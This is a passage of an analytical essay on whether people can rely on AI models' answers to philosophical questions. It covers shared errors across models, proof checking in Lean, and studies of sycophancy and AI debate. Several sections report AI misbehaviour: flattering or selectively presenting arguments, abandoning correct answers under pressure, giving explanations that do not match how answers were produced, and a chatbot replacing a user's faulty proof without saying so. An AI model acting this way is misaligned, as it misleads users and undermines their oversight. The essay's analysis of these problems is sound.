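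As a rough calculation, suppose there is an even chance that skill on checkable questions carries over to philosophy. If it does, the winning AI answers 90% of yes-or-no questions in philosophy correctly, and if not, 50%. A user should then expect it to be right 70% of the time. Further training that raised the 90% to 99% would raise her expectation only to 74.5%, while increasing the chance of carry-over from 50% to 80% would bring it to 82%. People could learn something about that chance by checking whether the rules that win in physics also win in a very different field, such as history, though history, unlike philosophy, has documents to check answers against.

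Shulman suggests a test closer to philosophy, which is to give an AI only what people knew in 1900 and see whether it can anticipate quantum mechanics. The evidence at the time did not settle the matter, so success would show some ability to reason well without decisive data. The main difficulty, he notes, is that there has been only one history, so there are few such questions, and training an AI on one of them can give away the answers to others.

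In the comments on Bentham's Bulldog's post, someone proposed also testing the AIs on philosophical cases where people are confident of the answer. The reader who had prompted this suggestion thought it an improvement but not enough, because good reasoning involves more than extrapolating from labelled examples. People can also ask whether the rules an AI follows are plausible in themselves. This seems correct, and it means somebody has to do some philosophy before trusting the AI's philosophy. Testing on confident cases has the same drawback, since someone must decide which answers to mark as right.

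The plan looks better when a moral dispute rests partly on facts. When Shulman was asked for a philosophical controversy that AI might resolve, he declined to name a current one and gave examples from the past. Opponents of admitting women to certain professions argued that women did not want to enter them, and he notes that if this were true, there would have been no need to keep women out. Opponents also predicted that reform would make society worse. An AI with a good record on checkable questions deserves some trust on factual claims like these, even if it deserves none on what justice requires.

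Shulman also claims less than Bentham's Bulldog's summary suggests. He says that extending well-tested rules to hard topics will probably give better answers than the way people usually handle those topics. That could be true even if the answers were still too unreliable to accept on an AI's word.

### Trusting what different systems agree on

Bentham's Bulldog would also train many different AIs and trust them where they agree. He argues that we should expect them to agree if they are getting at the truth. Shulman makes a similar point about factual disputes. Scientists of different religions agree on when the dinosaurs lived, and he expects that AIs trained for accuracy by people of every party and religion would also agree.

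Agreement between models can be very strong evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose five models are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions. All five are right 16.8% of the time (0.7⁵) and all five are wrong 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵), so a unanimous answer is right 98.6% of the time. But if on some questions all five copy one shared answer, perhaps from a view that is common in their training text, and that answer is right 70% of the time, then their unanimous answers to those questions are also right only 70% of the time.

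| How often the models copy a shared answer | How often all five agree | How often a unanimous answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 17% | 98.6% |
| 10% of the time | 25% | 87% |
| Half the time | 59% | 74% |
| Always | 100% | 70% |

Copying on just one question in ten raises the error rate of unanimous answers from 1.4% to about 13%. If the models copy half the time, a unanimous answer is hardly better than a single model's answer.

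Consulting more models does not help. With ten models that copy half the time, a unanimous answer is right only 71% of the time. Ten independent models seldom all agree, so nearly every unanimous answer is copied. If the five models instead split four to one, the majority is right 93% of the time, because they cannot all have copied the same answer. Real models probably share errors in a less all-or-nothing way, so this is not a reason to prefer split votes, but it shows why unanimity among similar systems deserves suspicion.

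Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of 71 AI models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, most of which had ten options, 349 models were tested, and pairs that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. The comparison with random choice exaggerates the problem somewhat, because people answering independently would also tend to choose the most tempting wrong answer.

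*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, an even more striking figure but one that is harder to interpret. Spiro asked the models for the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and concludes from their errors that the three amount to a single oracle with some noise. However, he defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so the shared outcome can make two models' errors correlate even if their forecasts are unrelated. If half of the events happened and two forecasters chose numbers independently at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the correlation between their errors would be 0.86. All three models also overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence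 of a shared fault.

People can measure shared errors like these on questions with known answers and then correct for them. In philosophy, they would have to guess both how much the models copy and how accurate they are. If five independent models were each right only 30% of the time on a certain kind of yes-or-no question, their unanimous answers would be wrong 98.6% of the time. Agreement is evidence that the models aren't just guessing, since five coin tosses all come out the same only one time in sixteen, but it can't rule out a shared bias. The AIs on Bentham's Bulldog's ladder and the AIs in Shulman's contest would probably have learned from much the same human writing, which makes agreement between the two methods weaker evidence than he suggests. Agreement would be stronger evidence for a conclusion that most of this writing rejects, because simple copying would not explain it.

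### Is philosophy a science like the others?

All of these proposals assume that good reasoning is much the same in philosophy as elsewhere. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, has long doubted this. He studies metaphilosophy, which asks what philosophy is and how it makes progress. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), he wrote that he was not making much progress and that almost nobody else was working on the subject. He thinks people understand how science works much better than they understand how philosophy works. If he is right, it would be suspicious for the same training methods to suit both equally well.

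*AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024) compares philosophy with hands, which image generators at the time drew badly even though they drew landscapes well. The essay lists several shared obstacles, such as a shortage of good training examples. But people can photograph more hands, they understand how hands are built, and they notice a sixth finger at once. Philosophy has no equivalent of these remedies. A later addition to the essay says that AI-generated hands had become much better. The essay's explanation for the difference still holds, because anyone can tell whether a picture of a hand has improved, so better hands need not mean that philosophy will also improve as models get larger.

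A commenter asked why AIs should not learn philosophy from the existing literature and human feedback, as they learn other skills. The commenter also expected people to notice if an AI were bad at philosophy, and saw no reason to treat philosophy differently from other subjects that are hard to evaluate, such as economic policy. Wei Dai replied that people can probably recover from bad economic policies. He also feared that AIs would become so persuasive that people could not defend themselves against bad philosophical arguments. On many of the commenter's other questions, he said only that he was very uncertain, which left a lot of room for risk.

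Timothy Williamson, formerly Wykeham Professor of Logic at Oxford, holds the opposing view. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) summarises his position that philosophy, like mathematics, is a science but not a natural one. On this view, philosophy differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from one another. Its methods overlap with theirs, and it advances through the small contributions of thousands of researchers rather than through a few visionaries. If so, AIs that can do the work of the natural and formal sciences could also do philosophy, and many copies could work on different parts of a problem at once. The post nevertheless concludes that Wei Dai is more likely to be right.

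A reply to the post argues against Williamson that philosophers have no theory of their own field like those that mathematicians and scientists have. Mathematicians have formal logic and set theory, and scientists have at least Solomonoff induction, an idealised theory of how to learn from data that considers every computable hypothesis and favours the simpler ones. Another commenter pointed out that geometers can define points and lines and then move on, whereas philosophers have to keep examining the concepts they use. The post's author answered that other sciences also depend on words and concepts, and saw at most a difference of degree.

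If Wei Dai is right, an AI's success in science is little evidence that it is good at philosophy, and a user should not accept its verdict on Newcomb's problem on that basis. She should also be wary if she finds its argument unusually convincing. If Williamson is right, success in science is better evidence, and the chance of carry-over in the calculation above should be higher. But that would not make the AI's verdict reliable, because human philosophers already use the methods he describes and are still divided on Newcomb's problem. An AI that had mastered those methods might only be as good as a leading philosopher, and a layperson has no adequate reason to defer to one leading philosopher when leading philosophers disagree.

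### Philosophy that people would endorse on reflection

Wei Dai and Williamson disagree about how hard it is to find the right answers. In his January 2026 essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith leaves open whether there is always a uniquely right answer. Carlsmith is a philosopher at Anthropic, but the essay gives his own views. He describes philosophy partly as extending familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. People start with intuitions about particular cases, propose a general principle, and adjust both until they fit together.

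Carlsmith asks whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. He is not sure there is a single correct way to extend existing moral practices to this case. People may still want it done *their* way, even if they cannot say exactly what that way is. He therefore wants AIs to do what he calls human-like philosophy, the kind humans would endorse on reflection, though he accepts that different people may endorse different things. A commenter on Wei Dai's 2023 post had gone further and suggested that there may be no correct way to do philosophy at all, and Wei Dai agreed that this was possible.

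On this view, an AI's moral verdict is closer to a prediction of what its user would conclude if she thought about the question long and well. She could partly test the prediction by thinking about the question herself, but the test is unreliable if the AI guides her thinking. Carlsmith imagines an AI that can predict how a person's answer will change depending on how it presents a question. Her agreement would then reflect the AI's choice of presentation, and there may be no fact about what she would have concluded without any presentation at all.

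If two users have different values, two well-functioning AIs could also give them opposite answers about the pigs without either AI being mistaken. If all the AIs agreed, it might be because they had learned the same human habits of thought. Their agreement would then be a reason to expect many people to endorse the answer, but not a reason to think that everyone ought to.

Carlsmith separates the ability to do human-like philosophy from the disposition to do it. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to have the ability, because they will know what humans would endorse, but worries more about whether they will act on that knowledge. This weakens any argument from track records. A very capable AI may know what a user would conclude on reflection and still tell her something else, for instance because its training rewarded answers that users liked.

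He thinks the disposition is especially hard to test in ethics. People cannot yet check a forecast about the distant future, but they can grade the same forecaster on shorter or older forecasts. In ethics, he writes, "you never get any empirical feedback of this kind". He is still fairly hopeful. He would train AIs on the best human examples, make use of good philosophy being easier to recognise than to produce, and examine both the AIs' conclusions and how they reach them. He therefore accepts much the same assumption about recognising good philosophy that the grading ladder depends on.

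### Two case studies of open-ended research

The closest thing to a direct test of whether skill carries over comes from AI research, where some work is easy to check and some takes judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers by human researchers that were not yet public. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect changes in the data reaching a certain kind of model. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. An author of each original paper then helped review the agent's work as if for a leading conference.

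The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The reviewers still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible hypotheses but dropped them after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried several ways of detecting changed data, failed, and concluded that no method of that kind could work. Its reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated this case with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw most of the same failures.

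The results are also relevant to the grading ladder. A separate AI reviewer never accepted the agents' drafts in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts, including the hasty conclusion about detection methods. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. This looks like a case of an AI recognising a fault it could not fix. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Another AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

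Two cases show very little, because an agent that wrote an acceptable paper half the time would fail twice in a row one time in four. The reviewers may have been harsher because they knew that an AI had written the papers and because they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. No human researchers attempted the same questions under the same limits, and the team could not test Anthropic's strongest model. The team plans further trials with newer models, but even a clear success would be limited evidence about philosophy. The reviewers could compare an agent's claims with their own experimental results, and philosophers usually have no such results to check against.

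## Does following an AI's argument amount to verifying it?

Like philosophers, mathematicians usually have no experimental results to check their claims against, but they can check a theorem's proof. If following an AI's argument ever amounts to verifying it, that should be true in mathematics, where each step either follows from what came before or doesn't.

Even in mathematics, a reader can follow an argument without verifying it. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a case that Kempe's method could not handle. Kempe's readers had followed the argument, in that each step seemed to them to lead to the next. But a check verifies a conclusion only if it would probably fail if something were wrong, and their reading did not meet that standard.

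### The four-colour theorem

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four color theorem in 1976 with the help of a computer. They showed that a smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, and that it could not contain any of them. Showing the second part took about 1,200 hours of computer time, far more work than anyone could repeat by hand.

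Thomas Tymoczko objected in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that mathematicians had always been able to survey a proof, meaning that they could go through all of it and see that it worked, but nobody had surveyed the four-color proof. Mathematicians believed part of it because a computer had reported success, and whether a computer is reliable is an empirical question. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who came to trust a genius named Simon so much that they wrote "Simon says" as a step in their proofs. He thought "by computer" was the same kind of step, although people have better grounds for trusting a computer.

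Tyler Burge's *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998) denies that relying on a computer makes the resulting knowledge empirical. A reader has to see the printout, but Burge holds that seeing it only gives her access to its contents, much as hearing gives a student access to a teacher's proof. She is then entitled to accept an intelligible statement presented as true, unless she has reasons for doubt. This version of the anti-reductionist view of testimony concerns when a reader may defer. Someone who accepts a theorem on this basis may well know it, but she has not verified it. With chatbots she has a standing reason for doubt, because they often present false statements as intelligibly as true ones.

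In *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009), Kenny Easwaran argued that mathematicians want proofs to be transferable, so that a relevant expert can become convinced by considering the steps, without relying on the author's word. One of his examples is a quick test of whether a large number is prime. The tester picks smaller numbers at random and does a short calculation with each. If the large number is not prime, at least three quarters of the possible picks would reveal this, so the chance that ten random picks would all miss it is less than one in a million. Yet mathematicians do not count the ten calculations as a proof. A reader can redo them all, but she cannot tell from the page whether the author picked the ten numbers at random or kept only those that gave the answer he wanted.

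An AI's proof can be as good as a human's by Easwaran's standard, because an expert who works through it relies on the AI only for the idea. A layperson who reads the same proof and finds nothing wrong with it may still have missed an error, as Kempe's readers did.

### What a proof assistant checks

In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the four-colour proof that a proof assistant could check in full. A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Lean, the one OpenAI uses, has a small core that accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions and earlier results. Someone who runs the check doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, human or AI. She does have to trust Lean and her computer, but many people have tested Lean on other proofs, and fluent writing doesn't affect its results. She can therefore verify a theorem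 without following its proof.

Lean does not check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Someone could prove that four colours are enough for any map with at most four regions and label this "the four-colour theorem", and Lean would accept the proof. Somebody who knows the subject has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, though this usually takes much less work than reading the proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes a release by OpenAI in August 2026 in which ten results, each with a formal proof, filled 249 pages. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI attributes the arguments to its model but takes responsibility for their correctness. Sparrow and colleagues found that most AI output lacks this kind of human backing.

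The formal proof may also differ from the written one. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty proof of a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and this product equals −1. When they asked the chatbot to write the argument in Lean, it found the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a proof that Lean accepted. A user who looked only at the result of the check would think that Lean had verified her own argument.

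Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the paper and the Lean code for a proof that OpenAI announced in September 2026. The proof is meant to show that a smooth flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. To bound one quantity, the paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five and so proves something weaker. Elsewhere the paper and the Lean code reach different bounds by different methods. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, mathematicians can rely on the theorem but still have to check the paper before using it to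 understand why the theorem is true.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithfully translating mathematical texts into Lean is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. Their claim is about all possible texts, so mathematicians can still compare one written proof with one formal proof, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they cover 372 families of related results and that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI warned that some results without formal proofs might have faults.

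The first faults in OpenAI's AI-generated mathematics manuscripts became known within a day of their release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 more. Accounts differ on who found the problems. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit by OpenAI, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

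In late November, Infobae still reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the work to be correct or fixable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried most about the results without Lean proofs. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems the model had failed to solve.

An example with invented figures shows why the failures matter. Suppose the model produces correct proofs for 300 of 4,000 problems and faulty ones for the other 3,700. If OpenAI's reviewers catch all but 2% of the faulty proofs, the company would publish 300 correct proofs and 74 faulty ones, so about one in five would be wrong. Readers who judged the proofs only by how rarely the reviewers missed a mistake would be much too confident. This problem doesn't arise for results checked in Lean, because a valid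 formal proof remains valid however many failed attempts came before it.

Experts have also had trouble following some of the papers. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Superinteressante's *Matematicalipse?* that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it incomprehensible. She asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the results, and it described at least one prominent result as a serious hallucination. That verdict also rests on an AI's authority, and an incomprehensible paper may still contain a correct proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told Scientific American that he would probably have deleted some of the papers if a stranger had emailed them to him.

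On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had solved part of another famous problem by proving the existence of Yang–Mills theory in physics. Hindustan Times reports that the company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists considers what to do with it. Until the proof is released, everyone else can only take the result on trust or suspend judgement.

### Why philosophy is different

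Anyone with some training could put both of the main arguments about Newcomb's problem into Lean. The dominance argument might use these premises:

1. The choice has no effect on what is in the boxes.
2. Whatever is in them, taking both pays $1,000 more.
3. If a choice has no effect on the state of the world, and one option pays more in every state, a rational person takes that option.

The argument for taking one box in Newcomb's problem relies on the payoffs, the assumption that the predictor is right 90% of the time about each choice, and the principle that a rational person takes the option with the highest expected value, using the probability of each state given the choice. Lean would accept both this argument and the argument for taking two boxes as valid. Their conclusions contradict each other, so at least one premise must be false, but Lean cannot show which one. The two sides disagree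 only about the principles of rational choice, which nobody knows how to check.

Mathematics also depends on unproved axioms, so the difference is partly one of degree. But mathematicians share a small set of axioms that they have used for over a century, while philosophers often bring new premises to each argument and disagree about them. A user can check only some of these premises. If an AI argues that people should not eat fish because fish feel pain, she can look up the biological evidence about pain, but not whether causing that pain is wrong.

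Checking validity is still useful, since many bad arguments are invalid. It also helps a reader locate the disagreement, because if she rejects the conclusion of a valid argument, she has to reject a premise. In Newcomb's problem, this leads her to the choice between two principles. She then has to judge them by trying them on other cases, such as Joe's choice of career.

### Selective presentation

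Suppose an AI shows a user only the expected-value argument. She redoes the multiplication, finds no mistake and is convinced. If the AI had shown her only the dominance argument, she would also have found no mistake and might have been just as convinced of the opposite conclusion. Her conviction therefore depends on which argument the AI gave her, and following the steps more carefully would not have revealed this.

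An AI can mislead a reader without saying anything false. If a question has ten independent considerations, five on each side, and each doubles the odds in favour of the side it supports, they cancel out. A reader who sees only the five in favour, and assumes there are no others, will go from even odds to 32 to 1. She will be about 97% confident, when the full evidence supports only 50%. Checking each of the five would not help, because they are all sound.

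The tester in Easwaran's prime-number example could mislead readers in the same way. Each calculation is correct, but readers don't know how the tester chose the calculations. With an AI, this kind of selection can happen without anyone intending it. A user who asks "Why is one-boxing right?" is asking only for arguments in its favor, and if she mentions which answer she prefers, a sycophantic model may select arguments that support it.

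Human authors also choose which arguments to present. But a published philosopher who left out the dominance argument would expect a critic to point out the omission, and a reader could find the criticism. A chatbot's private answer has only one reader, who may not know enough to notice what it omitted.

### When every premise is plausible

Doubts also add up over a long argument. Suppose an AI's argument has ten premises, and a careful reader thinks each is 95% likely to be true. If the premises are independent, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. She can therefore find every premise convincing and still have considerable reason to doubt that the whole argument is sound.

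| Probability of each premise | 3 premises | 10 premises | 20 premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 12% |

These figures estimate the probability that all the premises are true, not the probability of the conclusion. If the argument is valid, the conclusion is at least as probable as all the premises together, and it may be true for some other reason even if a premise is false. The probability that all ten premises are true also depends on how the doubts about them are related. If the same worry applies to all ten, they may all be true or all be false together, and the probability could be as high as 95%. If the doubts never overlap, it falls to 50%. Critics can also abuse the calculation by cutting an argument they dislike into twenty pieces and assigning a modest doubt to each.

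Still, a reader who finds a premise plausible tends to accept it and move on, in effect treating 95% confidence as certainty. Mathematicians can trust very long proofs because a proof assistant leaves almost no doubt about any step. The premises of a philosophical argument remain open to doubt, so a long argument needs much stronger premises than a short one to support its conclusion equally well. An AI can add premises with almost no effort, and the extra length may make its answer look more thorough.

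### Does it help to question the AI?

A user who suspects a gap in the AI's argument can ask about it. How much she learns from the answer depends on whether the AI responds differently to good and bad objections.

In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied how models respond when a user disagrees. They wrote 210 questions on subjects from health to religion, had 14 models answer them, and then challenged the answers with complaints such as "That's baseless" or "Your reasoning is flawed". Another AI model classified the 32,340 replies. The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it in 1.5%. In 85% of replies, they also validated the user, for example with praise or an apology. More than half of the replies with an explicit apology left the claim unchanged, so politeness is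 not a reliable sign that a model has conceded.

How often models dropped their claims varied widely. GPT-5.2, which had also helped write the questions, did so in 0.8% of replies and DeepSeek 7B in 40%. The classifications are rough. Two human annotators agreed on what had happened to the claim in only 69% of a sample, though they mostly disagreed about how much it had been revised. Alnasser and colleagues didn't judge which replies were appropriate, so the 65% could reflect justified firmness or stubbornness.

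In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) compared how models respond to right and wrong corrections. They gave nine models 1,000 factual and 2,000 moral questions with two options each, then told them, without giving a reason, that experts or most people favoured the other option. They collected 972,000 responses. With the strongest wording, models corrected wrong answers to factual questions 40.2% of the time and dropped right ones 31.8% of the time. On moral questions, the figures were 36.8% and 37.1%.

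These rates show what a user could learn from the AI's reaction when she pushes back. Suppose she and the AI disagree, and there is an even chance that she is right. The table gives the probability that she is right, given how the AI reacts.

| | If the AI gives way | If the AI holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, nine-model average | 56% | 47% |
| Factual questions, GPT-4o | 77% | 46% |
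| Moral questions, nine-model average | 50% | 50% |
| Moral questions, GPT-4o | 54% | 49% |

On factual questions, GPT-4o's surrender is worth something. On moral questions, neither surrender nor firmness tells her much.

The moral half of the experiment has a serious problem, however. Before any pressure, the models matched the moral answer key only 50.3% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. If a model's first answers bear no relation to the key, then pressure towards the key and pressure away from it are both just pressure against its first answer, and the model should give way to them equally often. Kim and Flanigan show that the pattern persists when models are confident or agree with one another, but confidence and agreement do not make the answers match the key. Oddly, even GPT-4o scored 48.6%, and the two-option format may not have presented the moral questions clearly. The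 models were also old by the time the paper appeared. Still, they abandoned more than a third of their moral answers when told that experts or a majority disagreed.

Asking models to reason before answering made this worse. On moral questions, they then gave way about 51% of the time in both directions. Telling them to judge independently of other people's opinions cut both rates to around 17%, reducing good corrections as much as bad ones.

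Neither experiment tested a user who offers a counterargument. If she replies to a one-box answer by describing Joe and his two possible fathers, the AI has an argument to assess, and its response might be more informative. She could also raise a bad objection in the same tone. If the AI backs down both times, she can't learn anything about the case of Joe from that. Its reply may still contain a new argument that she can examine for herself, which may be more useful to her than knowing whether it changed its answer.

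### Do the explanations match the choices?

A user who questions an AI about its reasons may assume that those reasons produced its answer. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations with choices in more than 600 responses by 13 models to six moral dilemmas. An AI judge sorted the explanations by Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment up to universal principles. It placed 86% of them in the top two stages, compared with about 20% of people. Explanations and choices were mostly aligned, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, tended to give high-stage explanations for choices that fitted lower stages better.

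Kasat and colleagues call this incoherent, but Kohlberg's scale is poorly suited to showing incoherence because its stages classify reasons, and people can defend the same choice with reasons from several stages. In his best-known dilemma, a man named Heinz might steal a drug for his dying wife because he would be lonely without her or because he thinks a life matters more than property. A mismatch between the stage of a choice and the stage of its explanation may therefore come from the scoring.

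Kim and Flanigan found a clearer mismatch between reasoning and answer when they classified 500 pieces of written-out reasoning in which a model had given way to misleading pressure. In about 35% of the factual cases, the reasoning reached the correct answer but the model then gave the other one. This happened in only 16% of the moral cases. In 82% of the moral cases, the pressure had affected the reasoning itself, so the explanation and the answer agreed. A reader therefore can't rule out this kind of distortion by checking that the two are consistent.

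Such mismatches between explanation and process hardly matter to someone who can test the argument on its merits. A user who relies partly on the AI's good record should be careful, because that record reflects the process that produces the answers, and the explanation may describe a different one. A flaw she finds in the explanation may also do little to weaken the case for the answer.

### Two AIs on opposite sides

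One remedy for selective presentation is to have another AI argue the other side. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Two AIs defend opposite answers and attack each other's arguments, and a human picks the winner. The judge does not need to survey everything, because each debater has an incentive to point out the weakest step in the other's case. The proposal rests on the hope that it is harder for a debater to lie than to expose the other's lie.

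Experiments have given debate some support. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge answers to questions about stories they had not read. These judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people who had read the story, and 74% after talking to a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters for a similar task in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they saw no arguments, and more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate.

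Debate helps judges less consistently when the debaters have no hidden text to quote. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) used AI models as judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and logic. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser throughout, but when they had the same information as the debaters, they did not reliably do better with debate than alone. Philosophy is more like these cases than the ones with hidden stories. A judge in a debate on Newcomb's problem already has all the facts, and neither debater could settle it by quoting a passage.

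In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested debate on more contested questions. Their judges, some of whom distrusted mainstream science, assessed claims about COVID-19 and climate change more accurately after an AI debate than after consulting a single AI. But even these claims had accepted answers, which the researchers needed to score the judges. Without those answers, they could have measured whether debate changed the judges' minds or made them more confident, but not whether it made their judgments more accurate.

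Debaters can also exploit compounding doubt, which Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020 as the problem of obfuscated arguments. A debater gives a long argument with a flaw that neither side can locate. The honest debater can say that the argument probably fails but cannot point to a step for the judge to examine, so the judge has to choose between a detailed case and a general suspicion of it.

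On Newcomb's problem, a debate would at least ensure that the user heard about dominance as well as expected value, but it probably wouldn't settle for her which principle is correct. Philosophers have debated the problem since 1969, with able advocates on both sides and judges who know the subject, and they are still divided.

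## What is missing when a true conclusion is held second-hand?

Most doubts about deferring to an AI on philosophy concern whether the AI is right. But suppose an AI correctly concludes that eating meat is wrong, and a user believes this only because she has excellent evidence that the AI gets such questions right. Many philosophers would still say that something is missing, and they said the same about deferring to human advisers long before chatbots existed.

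### McGrath's puzzle

In the standard case, a woman called Eleanor has always enjoyed meat but has recently realised that eating it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a friend she knows to be reliable, and believes the friend's answer that eating meat is wrong. Many people find it odd to take a friend's word on that question, though nobody would object if Eleanor had asked whether animals can suffer.

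Sarah McGrath, a philosopher at Princeton, discussed the problem in *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009). When Pierson and Gibert asked her about it in *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, she described a man who has looked at all the information about factory farming and thinks that using animals for food is fine. His wife tells him it is immoral, so he believes her and gives up meat. When people ask why he is a vegetarian, he says that his wife told him eating meat is wrong. The same sort of answer would be perfectly sensible if he were explaining why he turned left at a junction and his wife had the better sense of direction.

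McGrath calls the man's deference pure because his wife has no facts that he lacks. When a student writes down a history professor's verdict on which Nazi was the worst, his deference is impure, since he relies on the professor's knowledge of what each of them did. Nobody finds that strange. It also isn't strange to ask an outsider which side in a quarrel is being unfair, because the people quarrelling have a stake in the answer. A good deal of moral deference to chatbots is probably impure too, since the user may know little about, for example, how farms work.

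Deferring to someone else on a moral question seems odd, which is puzzling if moral questions have correct answers. Some people should then be better than others at finding those answers, and deferring to them should be as ordinary as deferring to a physicist. McGrath rejects the explanation that there are no correct answers, because what people find odd depends on how they think of morality and not on which theory of it is true, and people argue about abortion as though somebody were wrong. She was once excited by another explanation, which builds on Gilbert Ryle's idea that knowing right from wrong involves caring. On this explanation, people can't pick up caring from another person's words the way they can learn where a stadium is. McGrath gave this up because the belief seems to come first and the caring to follow, so someone who can get the belief from testimony should be able to come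 to care as well.

She herself thinks that moral deference is no worse in principle than other kinds, but that moral experts are hard to identify because nobody can check their answers without using moral judgement. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests that moral deference looks suspicious for the same reason that deferring to someone no better placed than oneself does. Neither explanation applies to the user who knows that the AI is reliable and better placed than she is. If her belief still seems defective, the reason must be something other than the risk of error.

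### Hills on moral understanding

In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) holds that understanding is missing. If his wife is reliable, the vegetarian may know that eating meat is wrong, but he does not grasp why. On Hills's account, understanding why a moral claim is true requires believing the claim, believing the right explanation of it, and having six abilities. The table illustrates these abilities with the claim, assumed here to be true, that buying factory-farmed chicken is wrong because the birds suffer greatly for a small benefit to people.

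| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | She follows a friend's account of what the birds suffer and why it matters. |
| Explain the claim in her own words | She can tell her brother why she no longer buys chicken. |
| Draw the conclusion from the reason | From the facts about suffering and benefit, she concludes that buying it is wrong. |
| Draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason | She learns how caged hens live and concludes that buying their eggs is wrong. |
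| Supply the reason for the conclusion | She hears only that buying chicken is wrong and can say why. |
| Supply the reason for a similar conclusion | She hears only that buying foie gras is wrong and can say why. |

Someone who has learned the sentence "it is wrong because the birds suffer" knows why the claim is true, but may be unable to say whether the same reason applies to eggs. Hills therefore compares understanding with know-how. People learn to swim by practising, and seldom by listening to an explanation, and she thinks the same is true of moral understanding.

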